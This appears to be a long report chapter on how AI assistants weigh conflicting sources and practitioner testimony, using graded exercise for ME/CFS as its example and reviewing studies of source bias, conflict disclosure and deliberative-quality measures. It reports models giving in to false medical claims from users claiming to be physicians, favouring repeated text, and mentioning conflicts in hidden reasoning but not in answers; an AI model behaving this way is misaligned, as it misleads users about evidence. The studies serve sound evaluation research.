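Suppose someone with ME/CFS asks whether to try a graded exercise programme. In NICE's current guideline, *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome*, the committee rejects both fixed increases in activity and any exercise programme offered as a cure. It also notes that clinics use the term "graded exercise therapy" in different ways, so a programme with that name may not be one it rejects.

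In the personalised programme that NICE still allows, the patient and a physiotherapist from an ME/CFS specialist team find a level of activity that doesn't make the symptoms worse. The patient then keeps activity steady at a lower level for a while before they adjust it up or down. Clinicians should explain that such programmes have made some people worse, helped others and made no difference to the rest. According to NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee relied partly on harms that patients had reported and on its members' own experience.

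An assistant could give a bare verdict:

> No. Graded exercise can make ME/CFS worse, so you should avoid it.

It could list the views:

> Experts and patients disagree about graded exercise. The PACE trial found that it reduces fatigue and is safe. Many patients say it made them worse. NICE tells clinicians not to offer it, but a Cochrane review found that exercise therapy probably reduces fatigue. I suggest discussing the options with your doctor.

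Or it could give a combined judgment and explain the dissent:

> I recommend turning down any programme that increases your activity in fixed steps. If you want to be more active, I suggest a personalised programme with a physiotherapist from an ME/CFS specialist team. Clinics use the name "graded exercise" for different things, so it would help to ask whether the steps are fixed. I'm fairly sure that exercise therapy eases fatigue a little on average in people well enough to attend a clinic, which is why some researchers defend it. I'm not sure how often it does lasting harm, because the trials were too small to tell and left out people too ill to travel. Many patients say they got much worse afterwards, and there is good reason to believe them, but their accounts can't show how often the therapy was the cause. My advice could change if a study compared relapses with and without the therapy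 in people as ill as you. If you rarely leave home, the trials are almost no guide to your risk. How much can you do on an ordinary day?

The table compares the three answers.

| Part | Bare verdict | List of views | Combined judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Avoid all graded exercise | None | Turn down fixed steps, but consider a personalised programme |
| Confidence | None given, so it sounds certain | None given | Fairly sure of a small average benefit, unsure about harm |
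| Who disagrees, and why | Missing | Names the parties but gives no reasons | Some researchers, because of the average benefit |
| What experience shows | Missing | Reports it without weighing it | Patients got worse, but nobody knows how often the therapy was the cause |
| What would change it | Missing | Missing | A study of relapses in people who are equally ill |
| What it means for the user | The same advice for everyone | "Discuss the options with your doctor" | Ask whether the steps are fixed, and consider how ill you are |

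The bare verdict is close to the guideline, and a patient who follows it will avoid the kind of programme that NICE rejects. But she might also refuse a personalised programme that could help her. If her doctor then tells her that trials found a benefit, she will not know whether the assistant considered those trials.

Every sentence in the list of views is defensible, but the list does little to help her decide. Cochrane's review includes the PACE trial, so the list presents some of the same evidence as if it came from two independent sources. It also doesn't explain how NICE and Cochrane could reach such different conclusions. Liu and colleagues observe that a report of statements like "A reports X; B reports Y" can seem balanced even though each statement takes only one side.

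The combined judgment covers all six parts, but it is about 170 words long, while the bare verdict is 12. Going by Steyvers's results, its length alone might make her trust it too much. A patient with no specialist team nearby also can't follow its main suggestion. The PACE researchers might object to its first sentence, and many patients might object to its claim about fatigue, but both groups could see which step they disputed.

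### When the user wants two sentences

Even the longer answer leaves out some details. Cochrane's *Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome* warns that its evidence comes from people diagnosed under either of two older sets of criteria. Neither set requires post-exertional malaise, so the results may not apply to people whose main problem is that symptom. A researcher would want to know this, but most patients would not miss it in a short answer.

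If a user asks for only two sentences, the assistant should keep whatever is most likely to affect what she does. It can first cut what would change the conclusion, because a study that nobody has done can't help her today. The names of the organisations and researchers can go next, as long as the reason for the disagreement stays. It can shorten the patients' experience and its own confidence to a few words each. The conclusion should stay, along with any condition that would reverse it for this user. For graded exercise, that might leave:

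> I recommend turning down any programme that raises your activity in fixed steps. People in trials had a little less fatigue on average, but many patients say they got much worse, and nobody knows how often the therapy was the cause. If you still want to be more active, you could ask for a personalised programme with a physiotherapist who specialises in ME/CFS.

This version still includes both the possible benefit and the possible harm, so she can ask for more detail if she would accept the risk. It omits that the trials excluded people who were too ill to travel. If she has said that she rarely leaves home, the assistant should restore the point about the trials and cut the average benefit instead, because that figure comes from people who were less ill than she is.

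The answer to a settled question can be much shorter. If a parent asks whether facilitated communication works, an assistant could reply: "No. When researchers showed the facilitator and the child different pictures, the typed answers never named the child's picture."

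## What current models do with conflicting sources

When an assistant answers the woman's question about graded exercise, it may find a guideline, a newspaper article and a patient's post that contradict one another. In 2026 several teams tested which source models follow when sources conflict, and whether they tell the user about the conflict. Most of the tests used invented facts or planted errors, so that the researchers knew the right answer or could rule out that the model was relying on what it already knew. None used real practical knowledge, such as a hill farmer's or a patient's, so the results apply to practitioners only by inference.

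### Who makes the claim

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models on 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers asked the models which version was right.

They first recorded the probability a model gave to each version when neither table named a source. They then added sources, such as a civil registry for one table and a social media user for the other, and measured the change:

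preference for a source = P(its version, with sources named) − P(its version, with no sources named)

If a model gave one version a 50 percent probability at first and 65 percent once the registry's name was on it, its preference for the registry would be 15 percentage points. The team showed each pair in both orders, because order can affect a model's choice.

Government sources influenced the models most, followed by newspapers, then named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both named people and social media users. All 13 gave more weight to a table with any named source than to one marked "No source available". They also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. An academic title gave a named person only slightly more weight.

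Repetition could reverse this ranking. When two social media users each supplied the same table and a government source supplied a conflicting one, every model favoured the social media version. The preference shifted by 34 points on average. It shifted by 30 points when one user's table appeared twice. But when a single table carried both users' names, the preference shifted by only 6 points and the models still favoured the government source. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

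The researchers also told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

A careful person who has two equally plausible versions and no other information might decline to choose between them. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 percent. Models' statements about which source is more credible also didn't reliably predict which one they favoured. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one source as more credible but had favoured the other when it resolved conflicts.

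In these tests, models had to choose between bare facts without reasoning step by step. They might behave differently when they write a full answer, or when one source plainly knows more about the subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found an individual, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than an institution, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

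A larger medical study found a similar pattern in more realistic text. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that false information misled the 20 models tested more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. The researchers used 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. *Accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation* found that an appeal to authority made models more likely to accept a false claim, while most other kinds of faulty argument made them less likely to.

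Models sometimes favour the less scientific speaker. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared models with adults in 24 countries on obscure New Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible. Models favoured the spiritual leader, and switched to the scientist only when the statement used the vocabulary of physics. This suggests that models favour the speaker whose role fits the subject, which could help practitioners who write about their own work.

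### How the claim is presented

A source can also gain influence by describing a method. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, had six models read a group chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and then give an estimate of their own. The chats were about customer retention, advertising returns and the spread of a disease. The researchers changed only how one source, such as an analyst, presented their figure. They measured that source's influence with a source preference index:

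SPI = (ŷ − c) ÷ (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources that took a side. An index of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else and gave only a number, the models mostly stayed with the majority. Adding a plausible description of how the analyst had reached the number moved the models' estimates most of the way towards it. When asked which source they would rely on most, models picked the analyst 7 to 36 percent of the time if the analyst gave only a number, and 62 to 98 percent if the method was described. Technical jargon that didn't suit the task had little effect on their estimates.

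Adding valid statistics to the description of a method increased the analyst's influence further. Across the three subjects, impossible statistics produced about 74 percent of that increase. In the retention chat, for example, the analyst claimed to have studied 2,400 customers and gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03 percent, but a real sample of that size would give a range of roughly 47 to 51 percent.

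When the models saw only the analyst's message and were told to review its statistics, all six identified the impossible range at least 95 percent of the time, but none caught a subtler error in the advertising example more than 23 percent of the time. In the group chat, they seldom used their ability to spot errors. In one trial, the other sources put retention at about 82 percent and the analyst put it at 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the analyst's range as suspicious in its reasoning but still estimated 52 to 55 percent, an index of 0.82 to 0.91.

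Pradhan and Goley then found that a general instruction to think critically made little difference. An instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics in all six models, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the index fell from 0.64 to 0.49 with impossible statistics and from 0.72 to 0.55 with valid ones.

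The researchers conclude that such prompts produce general scepticism instead of discernment. Results for two models were a little more encouraging when the researchers supplied a checklist of the exact errors to look for. The index for Claude Opus 4.5 fell by 0.39 with impossible statistics and by 0.18 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, it fell by 0.22 and 0.04. However, a user would rarely know in advance which errors to list.

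The form of genuine evidence matters too. A patient forum presents cases one at a time, while a trial report gives totals. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Same Answer, Different Future* by giving nine models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a sentence with the number of heads and tails. A statistician would treat the two as the same evidence. The researchers then added new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many tosses' worth of weight it had given the old evidence.

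The answer should have been 64 tosses. Depending on the model, it ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and the largest models did no better than the smallest. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, their answers for both forms fell between 58 and 67. An assistant might therefore weigh the cases it has read more consistently if it tallies them before judging, although a tally can't correct for who chose to post.

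Models can also lose accuracy because of how patients word their accounts. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had 1,000 exam-style medical cases retold in different voices with the same facts. Twelve fairly small models were on average 9.6 percentage points less accurate on retellings in a voice that reflected the patient's social or cultural background than on the original cases. Having the model rewrite the account as a clinical case before answering halved the gap.

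### Whether the user learns of the conflict

A model that follows the wrong source can still help the user by mentioning that another source disagrees. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The team began with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that suited the test and that each of the five models answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. For each question, another model wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer. The five models then read the document, chose an answer and justified it in two to four sentences. The team added questions from two older tests of the same kind.

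Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the answers mentioned it. On most sets of questions, the models chose the document's wrong answer more often than the right answer they had given before. The psychology documents misled them most often, and they mentioned the conflict least often on those questions. GPT-5.4 mentioned conflicts most often.

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and chat applications often hide it. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in this reasoning than in the answer, so a user who saw only the answer would have missed the warning. Claude mentioned conflicts more often in its answers than in its reasoning.

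The researchers also placed the false documents in realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the others when the stakes were high, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error. All five models noticed obvious errors much more often than plausible ones, flagging almost all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible.

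These tests count a model as successful when it keeps its original answer, because the documents were false. That standard would be wrong when practitioners know something the training text lacks. If a model had been trained in 1986 on text saying that soil binds caesium, it should have changed its answer when given a Cumbrian ecologist's warning about peat. Telling the user about the conflict would have been useful in both cases.

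Liu and colleagues developed ConflictScore to measure how well an answer reflects disagreement among the pages behind it. A language model first splits the answer into separate claims. It then labels every page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A page that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it. From these labels the method calculates two scores, both of which should be low:

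- The count score is the share of claims that at least one page supports and at least one contradicts.
- The ratio score is the number of contradicting pages divided by the number of supporting and contradicting pages, averaged over all claims.

Suppose three pages support the claim "graded exercise is safe" and one contradicts it. The claim counts as conflicted, and its ratio is 1/4. If the answer instead says that exercise helps some patients and makes others worse, each of the four pages may support part of that claim, and the ratio would fall to 0.

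In a test of the labelling on 2,293 examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether a claim was conflicted 93.5 percent of the time. The team then had three models each write 100 short reports from web pages that disagreed. Some prompts contained no advice about disagreement, some briefly told the model to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts, and some gave detailed rules. The table shows the count scores.

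| Model | No advice | Brief advice | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

About half of the claims supported only one side of a dispute, regardless of the prompt. The detailed rules made Qwen's score worse, perhaps because they led it to attribute separate one-sided claims to separate pages.

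Pointing out specific conflicts helped more. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9 percent of questions correctly with search results alone. Its score rose to 86.8 percent with an instruction to consider the evidence carefully, and to 89.0 percent when it could revise its answer after seeing which claims the pages disputed. Three other models gained between 1 and 2.4 points from the same feedback. But the feedback made some correct answers wrong. One model correctly said that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal.

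ConflictScore has a serious weakness on settled questions because it gives every page the same weight. If an assistant correctly writes that facilitators wrote the messages in facilitated communication, one page by a supporter of the method is enough to make that claim count as conflicted. An answer that treated the question as open could score better, even though it would be false balance. The score is useful for finding disagreements, but someone still has to judge whether the answer handled them correctly.

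### When the user claims experience

Sometimes the practitioner is the user. A nurse might tell the assistant that she knows from her work that its answer is wrong. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models accept a false medical claim from someone who says they are a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. The study used 500 questions, five models and 1.2 million trials. A doctor checked that every planted claim was false.

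Models gave in to false claims 7.0 percent of the time when the user challenged an earlier answer, and 2.5 percent of the time when the claim came with the original question. The table shows how the user's role affected how often models gave in to challenges. The odds ratios compare each role with a layperson and adjust for differences between questions and models.

| User's stated role | Model gave in | Odds ratio |
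|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 5.1% | 1 |
| Nurse | 5.8% | 1.23 |
| Medical student | 8.2% | 2.19 |
| Physician | 9.0% | 2.62 |

A working nurse usually has far more practical experience than a medical student, but the models accepted the student's false claims more often than the nurse's. This suggests that the models responded more to association with the medical profession's higher-status roles than to experience.

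GPT-OSS-120B gave in to physicians 0.5 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B gave in 21 percent of the time. Models gave in most often on questions about risk factors and how common something is, at 16.6 percent across all conditions and 13.7 percent even when their instructions included the right answer. The dispute between trials and patient surveys is partly about how common harm is, so it may be one of the questions on which models are easiest to sway.

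Invented references made models more likely to accept a false claim in the first message, but less likely to accept one in a later challenge. The models scrutinized the references more in their reasoning in the second case.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found that users' claimed expertise hardly affected models' accuracy on general knowledge questions. The study gave 14 models about 42,600 questions, with suggested answers in 21 wordings. Accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points between users who said they were experts in the subject, experts in something else or not experts. Users who sounded sure influenced the models more than those who sounded unsure.

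The wording with the greatest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28 percent. That result may exaggerate how much the suggestion influenced the models, because a model that repeated X could have been answering the question literally. An incorrect answer attributed to an outside expert cut accuracy by 16 points.

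The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In Ping and colleagues' trials, claiming to be a physician raised the rate of giving in by about 4 points, and claiming to be a nurse raised it by less than 1. Neither study included a user who had lived with the illness. Both measured harm by planting false claims, so a model that ignored every nurse would have scored well on the medical test, even if it also ignored nurses who were right. Seo and colleagues also tested correct suggestions, and found that larger models were better at resisting wrong ones but no better at correcting their own mistakes without help.

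### How far newer models have changed

Their developers have since replaced many of these models. *RealCLI* (2026) dates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to July 2026, and *Argo-Bench* (2026), from October, includes their successors. The table lists the models in the main studies and some newer ones from the same developers.

| Study | Models tested | Some newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 3 | Qwen3.8, OLMo 3.1, Llama 4, Gemma 4 |
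| Pradhan and Goley | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.4; Qwen 32B; OLMo 3.1 Think | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5; GPT-6.1 Sol; Qwen3.8 |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Liu and colleagues (reports) | GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen3-32B | GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8 |
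| Ping and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 |
| Seo and colleagues | Llama 3 and 4, Gemma 4, Qwen3, Ministral 3 | Qwen3.8 |

The source rankings in *Whose Facts Win?* come from the oldest models, so they are the least certain to hold today. Newer models have related problems. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on real biological data. The models read up to 16 experimental results, one at a time, and estimated the probability of a related hypothesis, for instance that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in one kind of cancer cell.

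Given one true and one false hypothesis, either model would give the true one a higher probability about three-quarters of the time. But the probabilities were generally too low, and by a standard measure of accuracy they were no better than answering 50 percent every time. The models also changed their estimates more than the evidence justified. A model like this might recognise that a trial favours a therapy and still be a poor guide to how confident a patient should be in it.

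### What this could mean for practitioners

Practitioners' testimony usually comes from individuals and seldom describes a method, so models that behave like those in the first two studies would tend to give it less weight than a government page or a research paper. This is an inference, because neither study used real testimony. The tests also provide no evidence that models would weigh a patient's report of a relapse separately from the patient's view of its cause, which they would need to do to discount testimony fairly.

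Repetition could have the opposite effect. If a search returns several copies of one patient's post, they might outweigh a guideline that appears only once. They might also outweigh a charity's survey of thousands of patients, because the survey appears as a single page, like the table with two users' names on it. However, Schuster and colleagues repeated identical tables, so their results don't show what would happen if many patients described similar experiences in their own words.

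A practitioner might gain influence by explaining how they know something, as a nurse does when she writes that she logged every fall on her ward for a year. But a clinic that sells a therapy could invent a similar log, and the models in the group chats gave impossible statistics much of the weight they gave valid ones.

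## Testing answers by the standards of deliberative democracy

An assistant can get every fact about graded exercise right and still describe patients' objections in a way no patient would recognise. Most tests of current models would miss this, because they check whether a model chose the correct fact or mentioned a conflict. Theorists of deliberative democracy have worked out what a fair hearing requires, and political scientists have used their work to build measures for debates and citizens' forums. These measures need some adjustment to apply to a written answer.

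### Five standards

Jürgen Habermas holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences. People find out which rules qualify by giving reasons and criticising one another's. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) summarises what he and other theorists require of such a discussion. Anyone competent may join in and make any claim. Speakers justify their claims, respect other groups and opposing arguments, consider the common good and say what they really think. Joshua Cohen adds that an ideal discussion aims at a consensus based on reasons, though real discussions often fail to reach one.

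In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson write that people who want to impose a decision on others owe them reasons they can understand.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out people's considered judgment, meaning what they would think about an issue if they had the time and information to work it through. Ordinary polls often record people's opinions on questions they have barely considered.

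The table turns these ideas into checks on a single written answer.

| Standard | In a discussion | In a written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everyone affected can take part | Does it cover the views of everyone the question affects, including people too ill to attend a clinic? |
| Reasons others can assess | Speakers give grounds that listeners can follow and dispute | Can a reader see what each claim rests on, and look it up? |
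| Respect | Speakers take other groups and their arguments seriously | Would the people who hold a view accept the description of it? |
| Equal hearing | An argument gets a reply on its merits, whoever makes it | Does a patient's claim about cause face the same test as a surgeon's? |
| Considered judgment | People decide after learning the facts and hearing objections | Could the reader now state the best argument against their own choice? |

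The table leaves out consensus and the common good because the woman with ME/CFS is making a private decision. It also leaves out sincerity, which Steenbergen and colleagues dropped from their measure because nobody can observe a speaker's true preferences.

An assistant can give both sides an equal hearing without giving them equal space, which would bring back false balance. For example, an answer about facilitated communication can give the facilitators a hearing in one sentence, if it explains why they felt the typist's hand move and why that feeling misled them.

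The sentence "Many patients say it made them worse" passes the inclusion check but fails the reasons check. It gives the patients' conclusion but not their reasons, such as relapses that began a day or two after each session, so readers can't assess whether the conclusion is justified.

### How citizens' forums use experts

A deliberative poll begins with a survey of a random sample of citizens. The organisers then give participants briefing material they have checked for accuracy and balance. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

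Somebody has to choose those experts. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which considered the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017, an advisory group of specialists helped the chair select speakers. Members also heard from campaign groups on both sides and listened to recorded accounts by women whom the law had affected, so they learned about those experiences directly instead of through an expert's summary. Denmark's consensus conferences, which began in the 1980s, gave the lay panel more control. Its members wrote the questions and helped choose the experts who would answer them.

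Organisers can't make these choices neutrally. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx acknowledge in *DeliberationBench* (2026) that experts decide what goes into the briefing even in Fishkin's polls. Forums limit the resulting bias by dividing the work. One group writes the briefing, opposing experts challenge it, and the citizens reach the conclusion. An assistant picks the sources, summarises them and draws the conclusion alone, and no opposing expert sees the summary before the user does.

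### Scoring how people argue

Steenbergen and colleagues developed the Discourse Quality Index to score speeches in parliament. Coders look only at speeches that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what someone should or should not do. They score each speech in seven categories:

- whether the speaker could take part without disruptive interruption
- how completely the speaker justifies the demand
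- whether the justification appeals to a group's interests or to the common good
- respect for the groups the policy is meant to help
- respect for other speakers' demands
- respect for counterarguments
- whether the speaker looks for a compromise

The justification scale runs from 0 to 3. "Doctors should not offer graded exercise" scores 0 because it gives no reason. Adding "patients have complained about it" raises the score to 1, because the speaker gives a reason but does not connect it to the demand. A speaker who explains the connection scores 2, for example by saying "Exertion sets off relapses in many patients, and a programme with fixed steps doesn't let them cut back." Two complete justifications score 3.

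The scale for counterarguments also runs from 0 to 3. A speaker scores 0 for ignoring them, 1 for mentioning them only to disparage them, 2 for acknowledging them neutrally and 3 for acknowledging their value.

Two of the developers tested the index on a 1998 House of Commons debate about policies for women. They coded 56 speeches separately and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5 percent. Agreement on the level of justification was lower, at 73 percent. Coders who had not helped develop the scales might agree less often.

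In that debate, a Conservative MP asked whether women's position had not improved over the previous twenty years, and the Labour speaker replied that she saw no reason for complacency. The coders gave her reply a 0 because it did not address whether things had improved. An assistant that writes "although some patients report problems, trials support the therapy" likewise mentions an objection without responding to it.

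Bächtiger and Lindell note that researchers have not established threshold values for high and low quality, so the index is more useful for comparing two answers than for approving one. It also does not measure whether the reasons are true, so a speaker who gives two complete justifications based on invented statistics still scores 3.

### Measuring shared reasoning

People can be polite without understanding one another. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures meta-consensus, which is agreement about which considerations matter and how they bear on the choice. For example, a doctor and a patient could both believe that graded exercise is worthwhile only if serious relapses are rare. If the doctor thinks they are rare and the patient thinks they are common, they will choose differently, but each can see why they disagree.

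To calculate the Deliberative Reason Index, researchers give each participant 20 to 40 statements about an issue and ask how far they agree with each. Participants also rank a handful of possible actions. For every pair of people, the researchers then calculate two correlations, which are 1 if two people's answers come in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. If c is the correlation between their views of the statements and p the correlation between their rankings of the actions, the index is

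DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − p| over all pairs).

If two people have a correlation of 0.8 on the considerations but only 0.3 on the actions, the gap is 0.5 and their index is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. They see the issue in much the same way, but something else is making their choices differ. Two opponents with correlations of −0.4 on both have no gap and score 1, because they disagree about what to do as much as they disagree about the issue. If a third person joined the first two and the gaps for the three pairs were 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the average gap would be 0.2 and the group's index 0.6.

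Niemeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a citizens' jury on a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. Twelve people considered statements such as "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism", and ranked five options, from sealing the road to closing it. They already agreed on many considerations, but misleading claims by environmental and development campaigners had divided them over what to do. The jury's index rose from −0.07 before the discussion to 0.49 afterwards.

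The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums the team studied. In a Swedish study of begging policy, it rose substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys. Early work on building the group influenced the gains most, especially when participants drew up their own rules for the discussion.

The index describes a group of people, so researchers can't calculate it for a written answer. But they could survey doctors, researchers and patients before and after they read an assistant's answer on graded exercise. If the answer helped them see where they really disagreed, the index should rise.

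A rise could also mean that everyone had adopted the assistant's framing of the issue. Niemeyer and colleagues consider this risk with expert speakers and think it unlikely where participants hear competing views. They also see nothing wrong with people adopting an expert's framework after reflection. Both points are less reassuring for readers of a single answer, who have only one source and may not reflect much.

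By design, the index does not measure whether a group's conclusions are right. A group of facilitators who all trusted their sense of the typist's hand and wanted more funding for facilitated communication could score very well.

### When models deliberate with one another

An assistant might try to meet these standards by staging a discussion among simulated participants. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents. The runs covered 12 subjects from real citizens' assemblies and used 11 set-ups based on models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In every run, the agents took a survey twice. In a third of the runs, they had no discussion between the surveys, which provided a comparison. In the rest, they discussed the subject for two rounds between the surveys, with either a brief instruction to deliberate or detailed advice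 on how to do it well.

The agents were very courteous. They averaged 2.94 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, which runs from 0 to 4, while people in a European deliberative poll averaged 2.98. The table compares agents given detailed advice with people on the other measures.

| | Citizens' assemblies | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
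| Spread of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in spread | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The spread is the average distance between two participants' survey answers. The agents began with about a third of the human spread, and discussion brought people closer together but moved the agents slightly apart. The small rise in the index also depended on the subject. It was largest, at about 0.24, for a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and the index fell for Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala. With only 12 subjects, the results for each one are uncertain.

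Flechtner also gave each agent a viewpoint drawn from real participants' survey answers. In 60 runs, this raised the starting spread to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations without changing how they ranked the policies. People in assemblies had come to agree more about both, with a larger shift on the policies than on the considerations.

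Flechtner concludes that a model that "considers both sides" does not necessarily combine them. The same concern applies to the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group to endorse, because people can approve a statement without reasoning together.

The evidence for this conclusion is good for simulated assemblies but weaker for single answers, which the study did not test. Also, a narrow range of views is a fault only where a wide range would be reasonable. If five agents all say that facilitators wrote the messages in facilitated communication, the evidence supports them. But five similar agents answering how much risk a patient should accept would leave out most of what real patients think.

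Flechtner would let models summarise information, translate or suggest overlooked considerations, but leave the deliberating to people. The woman with ME/CFS could use an assistant this way, but she should not trust its conclusion more because it shows her a transcript of simulated patients arguing with simulated doctors.

### Counting the views an answer covers

An answer shows Overton pluralism if it covers the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

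Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend two scores:

coverage = views in the answer that people hold ÷ all views that people hold

validity = views in the answer that people hold ÷ all views in the answer

Suppose people hold five views on a question, and a model gives four views, three of them among those five. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. Without the validity score, a model could improve its result by listing every position it can generate. Someone also has to remove duplicates, so that two wordings of one view do not count as two. Unlike ConflictScore, which counts the pages for and against each claim, these scores give a view no extra credit for appearing on many pages.

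Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether answers represented them. In their test, OvertonBench, 1,208 Americans each took three of 60 questions about values and politics. Participants wrote their own view and rated eight models' answers from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). They also voted on statements by other participants, and the researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. An answer covered a group's view if the group's members rated it at least 4 on average.

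The eight models each covered between 35 and 41 percent of the views. Only 69 percent of the views were covered by at least one model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

A compromise can fail to represent most people's views, as happened with a question about carbon emissions. Of the 60 people who answered it, 49 wanted strict rules, 8 wanted companies to be free to emit, and 3 wanted regulation balanced against economic growth. Llama 4 Maverick's answer recommended a balanced approach, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that it represented only the group of three. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini favored strict rules and represented only the group of 49. Each answer covered one of the three views, so both models scored 0.33. When the scores were weighted by group size, o4-mini scored 0.82 and Llama 0.05.

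The weighted score suits a question about public opinion, but it would be a poor choice for a dispute where a small group knows something the others don't. The unweighted score protects small groups, but it gives three people's opinion as much influence as 49 people's.

An answer that seems neutral may still leave views out. Across seven of the models, those with better coverage tended to seem more politically slanted in an earlier study (correlation −0.41), although with so few models this could easily be chance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes judging neutrality by whether opposing groups approve of an answer. This test works better for political questions than for settled facts, since a family that believes in facilitated communication is unlikely to approve of a correct answer about it.

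Scores also depend on what counts as covering a view. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports an average coverage of 0.86 for models that explained their decisions in medical cases. A program checked whether each explanation mentioned the values on either side, such as a patient's right to choose. OvertonBench used different questions and models, but the scores probably differ partly because mentioning a value is easier than satisfying the people who hold it.

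The views an assistant covers can also depend on what the user has said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. If the woman says she thinks exercise will help her, an assistant may leave out the views of patients who would warn her against it. A test that used only neutral questions would not detect this.

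OvertonBench rightly avoids questions that depend on factual recall. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it, so a popular mistake could qualify. Coverage is therefore a suitable measure for answers about how much risk a patient should accept, but not for answers about whether a therapy causes relapses.

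### Comparing changes of opinion

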